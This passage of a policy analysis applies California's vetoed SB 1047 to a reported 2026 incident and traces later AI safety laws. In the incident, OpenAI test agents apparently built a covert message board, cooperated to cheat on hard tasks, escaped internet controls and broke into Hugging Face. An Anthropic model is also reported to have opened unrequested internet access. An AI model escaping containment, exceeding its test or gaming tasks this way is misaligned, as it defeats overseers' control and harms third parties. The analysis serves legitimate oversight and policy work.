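| Were OpenAI's two models covered models? | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably for the research model | High for Sol, fairly high for the other |
| Did OpenAI need a protocol for a model it would never release? | Yes, before training began | High |
| Did weak test environments breach the cybersecurity duty? | Probably not | Medium |
| Did OpenAI lack the required ability to shut down promptly? | Unclear | Low |
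| Did it fail to take reasonable care over other safety measures? | The state could have argued so | Low |
| Did the ban on unsafe use cover the tests? | Probably not | Medium |
| Was the Hugging Face attack an AI safety incident? | Yes | Fairly high |
| Were Anthropic's breaches AI safety incidents? | Probably | Medium |
| Was the alleged Medicare access an AI safety incident? | Perhaps | Low |
| When was OpenAI's report on its agents due? | 8 July on a strong reading, 23 July at the latest | Medium |
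| Could the state have sought a large fine? | Yes, if it proved that a violation led to the theft | High on the theft, low on the violation |
| Did OpenAI need an audit in 2026? | Yes, but not necessarily before July | High |

The research model's status under the bill would have depended on how OpenAI made it. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI trained it from scratch, it very probably passed both the computing and the cost thresholds. If OpenAI instead trained an existing model further, its status would have depended on the scale of that extra training, and a run costing less than $10 million would have fallen into the gap that the August drafting left.

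The bill's duties before training, including the duty to publish a protocol, applied whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. This matters because an internal research model caused most of the damage.

The cybersecurity duty fits the attack less well than its name suggests. The California Legislature wrote it to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model, not to protect companies like Hugging Face from the model. The state might have argued that a model that escapes its test is being misused, but it would have had a better case under the bill's general duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures". That duty concerned unreasonable risks of critical harm, so a prosecutor would have had to show that a badly contained hacking test carried a real danger of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, not just a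 break-in at another technology company.

OpenAI's shutdown was slow, though it is unclear whether OpenAI could not act faster or chose to proceed in stages. It began stopping the hacking tests after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI was also slow to respond on 20 September, when it detected another agent's escape within minutes but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

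The bill did not require the shutdown to be automatic. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). A switch would not have been enough in June, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests but decided they did not need to.

### The exception for testing

The bill's ban on unsafe use exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an evaluation, so the exemption would probably have applied.

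The state could have contested this by arguing that the evaluation was not "reasonable". Testing a model's hacking ability with the filters off is a sensible way to measure how dangerous it is, but doing so again on 7 July, two days after discovering a serious compromise of an internal service that the agents used, is harder to defend. OpenAI would have replied that it had repaired the known faults, and that the bill's wording concerned the purpose of the test, not the quality of the test environment. The bill did not define a reasonable evaluation, so either side might have won.

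The exception may not have covered everything OpenAI did with the research model. A small number of its staff used the model "for internal research", according to OpenAI's technical report. If some of that research was unrelated to training or testing the model, the exception would not have covered it, and OpenAI would first have had to assess whether the model could enable a critical harm. It is unclear from the public accounts what the staff used the model for.

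The exception also removed the duty to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable, which would have been useful to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI discovered whose agents were responsible. If the agents had been traceable, Hugging Face might have learned this sooner. OpenAI would have owed this duty for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, but probably not for the research model that did most of the damage.

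Still, without the exception the bill would have had a perverse result, because it required developers to test whether a model was dangerous before release, and a company cannot do that without running the model. Hacking tests like the one at OpenAI are among the most obvious ways to comply, so the bill would have encouraged companies to do more of the testing that went wrong in July, while leaving the safety of the tests themselves to the general duty of reasonable care.

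### When the 72 hours began

The Hugging Face attack fits two of the bill's four kinds of AI safety incident: a model behaving autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of controls.

OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only within the test. KQED describes an earlier case at Anthropic, in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, but it then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested.

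An incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed a risk, since the models were just as capable the day before. But the state would have had a good case that the attack increased the risk, because unsupervised agents held working credentials to another company's production systems for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later called the incident a "warning shot", which would have made it awkward for the company to claim that the incident was too minor to report.

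The same test would have given less certain results in other cases. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, which led to breaches at three organisations, look like a failure of controls, but whether the failure was critical depends on details such as what the models could reach. In the Medicare portal case, the state would have had to explain how access to non-public data made mass casualties or enormous damage more likely. It might have had to rely on what the access revealed about OpenAI's controls more generally.

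The reporting deadline is harder to apply, because the 72 hours could begin as soon as OpenAI had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table counts 72 hours from each point in OpenAI's account when its staff learned something important.

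| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | Report due | Case for starting the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 29 May | Weak |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | 30 June | Moderate |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service that agents used | 8 July | Strong |
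| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious agent activity | 22 July | Very strong |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 23 July | Conclusive |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the importance of the agents' messages. This would have been a partial defence at best. The deadline depended on what "the developer" knew, and courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. The wording about a reasonable belief also meant a company could not delay its report just because nobody had drawn the obvious conclusion.

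This timeline also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim, as described in the state's complaint, that it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. The claim may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own reports show that some of its staff knew weeks earlier that agents had defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

### Whether the state could have fined OpenAI

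By July 2026 the bill's large fines would have been in effect, and the attack caused the sort of harm they required. The agents copied private code and data, which probably counts as "theft or misappropriation of property" even though Hugging Face kept its own copies.

But the theft had to result from a violation by OpenAI. If the agents had got out because OpenAI failed to carry out its protocol as written, the state could easily have explained the connection to a judge. A late report would have been a poor basis for a fine. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July compromise by 8 July and had not done so, the state would have had to prove that a timely report would have led somebody to stop the tests before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

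An injunction would have required proof of a violation, but not proof of this harm. A judge might have ordered OpenAI to rewrite its shutdown conditions or to suspend hacking tests until the tests were secure. Such an order, issued after the attack, could have reduced the risk of another.

### What an audit in early 2026 would have examined

OpenAI began the relevant training runs for its new research models in May and June, so an auditor working in January or February could not have examined the model that led the attack. The auditor would instead have reviewed the standing arrangements for testing models like it.

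Those arrangements had some visible weaknesses. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for an internal service that supplied them with software, and the agents used those credentials to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. An ordinary security auditor might well have objected to the shared credentials. The auditor would also have had to assess internal controls, and so should have asked who could stop a test and whether alignment researchers and security staff told each other about strange behaviour. After the attack, OpenAI promised to centralise its response to incidents, which suggests that coordination had been weak.

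An auditor would have been less likely to find the flaws that finally let the agents out. OpenAI describes these flaws as previously unknown, even to the company that made the software. OpenAI also considered its internal service a safety measure because it let agents install software without direct contact with the internet, and an auditor following the "best practices" of early 2026 could easily have agreed.

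The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that by the summer, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. An auditor who knew about that pattern would have had good reason to test whether agents could escape. But the bill set no date within the year for the first audits, so they might have come too early to benefit from METR's work or too late to affect the July tests.

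Even a late audit would have covered OpenAI's safeguards and its response, which the METR and Redwood inquiry left out. OpenAI could persuade investigators it had invited to omit those subjects, but it could not lawfully have persuaded an auditor to do so, because the auditor's report would have had to assess OpenAI's compliance with every safety duty.

### Would the bill have prevented the attack?

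Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have made companies take additional measures against loss of control. The events of 27 June and 5 July best support his claim, because on both dates OpenAI's staff knew something was wrong and could have stopped the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff resumed the tests on 7 July after only repairing the known faults, and the agents regained internet access the next day. Resuming on that basis would have been unlawful if the shutdown conditions in OpenAI's protocol had required a halt whenever agents took control of internal systems without permission.

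OpenAI already had a suitable precaution. It concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had removed restrictions to measure what its models could do, but a monitor that only alerted staff could have run during the test without restricting the models or distorting the measurement. In a dispute about reasonable care, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it was unable to use a system it was already using elsewhere.

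However, OpenAI would have written its own protocol, and the bill directed it to consider critical harms. OpenAI might have promised to shut down a model that could help build a biological weapon but written nothing about one that tampered with an internal software service. Few people drafting a protocol would have foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat on a test.

Some causes also lay in how OpenAI had trained and tested the agents, which the bill addressed only in general terms. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up and kept looking for a way through. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But it found this with monitors it had improved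 using its knowledge of the attack.

The alleged escape on 20 September is the best evidence that the bill would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had been under public scrutiny for two months, brought in outside experts and tightened its test environments. If an agent still escaped, a statutory duty in the spring would probably not have kept every agent contained. The bill might have made staff stop the tests in time to prevent the attack, but the attack would more likely have happened anyway.

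### Would OpenAI have noticed sooner?

The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had first seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert.

The bill's best chance of shortening it was to improve communication within OpenAI. Different groups of staff had seen different parts of the problem in May, June and early July, and the people handling the July compromise did not realise what the earlier sightings meant. A company with 72 hours to report an incident needs someone to collect such sightings and decide whether the law requires a report. That person might have connected the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the compromised service by 5 July. Having to ask whether an event was reportable would also have made it harder for staff to treat each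 alert as an isolated technical fault.

A duty to report known incidents doesn't cover incidents a company has failed to notice. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare access until August, no reporting deadline could have begun in June. The same applies to Anthropic's breaches from April, if its staff discovered them only in July. A reporting duty can even give a careless company a reason not to look for incidents, since better monitoring finds more incidents to report.

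A court or an auditor could have treated poor monitoring as a failure to take reasonable care, which would have countered that incentive. But somebody would have had to recognise the gap before the agents used it, so the bill could plausibly have led to earlier detection in July but could not have been relied on to do so.

### Would the state have known sooner?

The bill's most probable effect would have been on what officials knew, although less about the Hugging Face attack than about the incidents around it. If the reporting period began on 5 July, the Attorney General would have received a report 13 days before OpenAI's public disclosure. If it began on 19 or 20 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack before the deadline, and the bill would have made no difference.

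The amended bill could have made more difference in the less famous incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right, more than 50 remained unpublished. Under the amended bill, OpenAI would have had to send the Attorney General a report on each incident that met the bill's definition, even without a subpoena. If the Medicare access qualified, he would have heard about it in August, rather than after OpenAI told Australia in September.

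A series of reports starting in the spring could have revealed a pattern that was not obvious from any single report. SB 53 did not require a report even on the Hugging Face attack, so the state learned most of this from press releases, outside researchers and its own investigation.

Some incidents would still have gone unreported, because a company could have decided that a small escape did not qualify, and the Attorney General would have had no easy way to find out. He also would not have had to pass on the reports he received, so neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government could have relied on California to warn them.

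Speed would also have been a problem in July. A report sent on Wednesday 8 July would probably have described a compromised software service inside OpenAI, with no mention of Hugging Face, and the office receiving it had no specialist staff to interpret it. The agents broke into Hugging Face that Saturday, so within three days somebody would have had to understand the report, contact OpenAI, and persuade either the company or a judge to stop the tests.

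## Whether a weakened law would have helped or hindered stronger ones

Even if the amended bill had prevented no disaster by itself, it could have lowered the risk by making a stronger law easier to pass, or raised it by delaying one. Commentators made opposite predictions about this in August 2024, and parts of both can be checked against what legislators and governors have done since the veto.

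### The predictions of August 2024

Marcus thought that signing the bill would make AI regulation look ordinary. The industry had warned that companies would leave California and innovation would suffer. If the bill took effect and neither happened, legislators would have less reason to believe the same warnings about the next bill. Bengio had made a similar point to him by email. Marcus also predicted that if the bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win. He expected that "nobody will bother" to try again and that later state and federal efforts would suffer.

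Eleveld and Jaisimha hoped legislators would build on the bill, but feared they would instead think they had already dealt with AI. Such complacency is plausible, because legislators have little time and dislike reopening a debate they have just finished. With a weak law in place, opponents of a stronger one can also credibly argue for waiting to see how the existing law works.

### From the veto to SB 53

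Within two months of the veto, Wiener was working on a new bill that could win "broader support", he said in CalMatters' *California’s ‘Trump-Proofing’ Likely Won’t Include AI* (2024).

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group still warned that AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms" without proper safeguards, and that the chance to set good rules might not last indefinitely.

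The experts agreed with one of Newsom's main objections, that size alone was a poor way to choose which models to regulate. They thought the state should also consider evaluations of a model's risks and its effects on its users. But they also wanted outside evaluators to check developers' claims (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*), which was close to the purpose of the audits in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

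In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the group's advice. Legislators then cut it back in the last weeks of the session. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that these cuts removed outside audits, whistleblower protection for contractors and the duty to report a model's theft even if no one had been hurt. Asked by the newspaper, a spokesperson for Wiener said his office could not say who had made the individual edits or why.

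The final law kept SB 1047's published safety plans, a narrower form of its incident reports, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research. It passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Marcus was therefore wrong that nobody would try again, but he had better grounds for fearing that the industry would grow more confident. Technology companies spent millions on lobbying in 2025 and threatened to leave the state, and activists thought these tactics had worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don’t flee* (2025). If SB 1047 had been in force for most of that year and no large developer had left, the threat would have been less convincing. But if a company had left for unrelated reasons, opponents would have blamed the law.

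The veto may also have widened support for regulation. People who distrusted Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, took seriously a report co-led by one of its opponents. Dean Ball, another critic of that bill, later advised Ziosi and colleagues on their report about implementing SB 53. But gaining this wider agreement meant accepting a law that required much less of developers.

### New York's law and the federal order

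New York's legislature stayed closer to SB 1047 than California's did. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed in June 2025, would have let officials read the redacted parts of safety plans and would have set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Developers would have had to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The list of reportable events was much like SB 1047's.

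Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine to $3 million and moved the bill away from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and closer to SB 53, which California had enacted. This is some of the best evidence that a first law influences later ones. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Hochul would have had a stricter Californian law to match, though she might still have chosen something lighter. States do not always match California's law, and Illinois has since gone beyond SB 53 by requiring audits from 2028.

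The federal government pushed against state regulation of AI. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* lists exemptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but none for catastrophic risk.

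The order did not repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later, or stop California from legislating. In 2026 the state's legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom returned to several of SB 1047's ideas after the attack on Hugging Face. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told POLITICO, and he blamed the Trump administration for doing nothing (*Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI*, California Political Review, 2026). On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, a means of shutting models down, and wider incident reporting. Wiener told CalMatters he was glad that the framework he laid out in 2024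 was still guiding policy. Nine days before the order, Pho had reported Wiener's view that Newsom was wrong to choose a narrower law.

The Government Operations Agency, to which the amended bill would have given the job of writing audit rules, prepared the recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released them on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. They go further than the bill he vetoed in several ways:

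| Subject | Amended bill | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own plan, which must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer writes its own plan | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | None | Licensed auditors throughout training, development and use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 48 hours for critical incidents, with more kinds of incident covered |
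| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down; a judge could order it | No such duty | Developer must demonstrate the ability; officials could order it at once |
| AI that designs AI | Only general limits on use inside the company | Developer describes the risks of internal use | Developer discloses the computing power it uses; state may set limits |
| Whistleblowers | Includes contractors | Only employees responsible for safety | Adds contractors and former employees |

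The proposed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests, and the state could revoke their licences if they lacked skill or independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that officials might also assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of the pressure on auditors to please their clients. A surcharge on auditors' fees would pay for CalCompute. SB 1047 had also included CalCompute but made it depend on funding the legislature had not yet provided, according to LegiPlex.

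The emergency power is the largest change. Under SB 1047, the state could have forced a developer to stop only after the Attorney General persuaded a judge. Under the proposals, officials could halt a model without going to court first if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

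Such a power could have been useful in July 2026. OpenAI's staff found the compromise on 5 July. If the company had reported it within a 48-hour deadline, the state would have had the report by 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Officials could then have stopped the tests without going to a judge, provided they understood what the report meant.

The proposed limits on AI research have no close equivalent in SB 1047. They concern recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The amended bill addressed such work only through its general ban on unsafe use. The new proposals would let the state cap it and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting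 even stronger* (2026), the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm and make the dangers visible.

None of this is law. In KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), Newsom said he wanted the legislature to act within 30 days because he expected his successor to take five or six months longer. A special session could also have put the rules into force sooner, since its laws take effect 91 days after it ends, while most laws passed in 2027 will not take effect until January 2028.

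As of 2 December 2026, Newsom had not called a special session. Legislative expert Chris Micheli thought he was unlikely to, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Every bill left over from the previous session had lapsed, so supporters would have to introduce new ones.

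Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener has won the congressional seat of Nancy Pelosi, who publicly opposed SB 1047, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress.

### Whether Congress or the courts would have blocked the bill

The bill could have set a precedent only if it had stayed in force. A signed SB 1047 would have been the strictest AI safety law in the country when Trump took office on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after its core duties took effect. Companies that wanted Congress to override state laws could have pointed to real compliance costs instead of hypothetical ones. They might also have found allies among the eight California Democrats in Congress who had opposed the bill.

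But House Republicans tried to ban state AI laws even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so they did not need the bill to provoke them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban shortly after a compromise had collapsed, so senators opposed the ban less firmly than the margin suggests. Even so, SB 1047 would have had to change dozens of votes for the ban to pass. It would more probably have hastened the executive order than an act of Congress, and a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

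A lawsuit was more likely. Developers could have argued that California was regulating the whole country's AI industry, but the US Supreme Court had made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Developers had a better argument under the First Amendment. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. In September, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies explain how they treated categories such as hate speech. A developer might have used these rulings to challenge its duty to publish a protocol or its duty to tell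 the state which critical harms its model could cause. The state would have replied that a plan for preventing a biological attack concerns product safety, not opinions about acceptable speech.

Even if a court had accepted the developer's argument, it could have left the cybersecurity and shutdown duties in place, because they require little speech. Legislatures also sometimes return to a subject after a defeat in court. The children's privacy law in the August 2024 case spent years in litigation, and in 2026 California replaced it with a similar but stricter one.

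### Whether the veto delayed stronger rules

The return of SB 1047's ideas suggests that the veto delayed AI regulation in California. The bill would have required yearly audits from 2026, while audits under the November proposals would probably start in 2028 at the earliest, unless legislators pass an urgency law by a two-thirds vote. The delay for broad incident reporting is a year longer, because the bill would have required it from January 2025. These estimates assume that the legislature would not have changed or postponed SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it, which is uncertain. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

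A rival explanation is that incidents move legislators more than earlier statutes do. Newsom's account supports this, since he named the Hugging Face attack as the reason for acting. Before the attack, California had agreed only to make developers disclose their safety practices, not to control what they did. About two months after the attack, Newsom was asking how to shut models down.

The attack cannot be the whole explanation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law before it. Newsom signed the auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026, but legislators had been considering them since early 2025. The agencies answered his order in less than two months, partly because Wiener's bills and the 2025 expert report had already addressed many of the same questions. The attack seems to have prompted politicians to want stronger rules when they did, while earlier work gave them proposals to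 choose from. That work was available even though SB 1047 had failed, which weakens the case that Newsom needed to sign the bill for its ideas to survive.

If SB 1047 had been in force in July 2026, legislators could have strengthened an existing system of audits and reports instead of proposing a new one. But the attack might have damaged the law's reputation, since opponents could have said that California had regulated frontier AI for eighteen months and the agents had escaped anyway.

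SB 53, a weak law that Newsom did sign, provides the closest test of the complacency prediction. Efforts to regulate AI continued after he signed it. In January 2026, the month it took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was already assessing a proposed ballot measure to create a state AI safety commission. Child safety followed a similar course. Newsom signed one law on companion chatbots in 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, then signed additional protections, including independent audits, in September 2026. Still, the auditing laws passed after SB 53 do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so legislators may have been content with modest steps until the attack.

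By a rough calculation, the amended bill would have done more harm than good only if complacency had delayed a stronger law by more than eighteen months. Suppose the bill would have lowered the yearly probability of a critical harm by 0.1 percentage points, and a stronger law would lower it by 0.3. If the stronger law arrives in 2028 either way, three years of the amended bill remove 0.3 points of risk. If the bill delays the stronger law, each year of delay adds back 0.2 points, the difference between the two laws, so eighteen months of delay cancel the benefit. The break-even delay is shorter if SB 53 would have provided some of the same protection anyway. Legislators who thought they had dealt with AI could easily have waited that long in a quiet period, but probably not after the summer of 2026.
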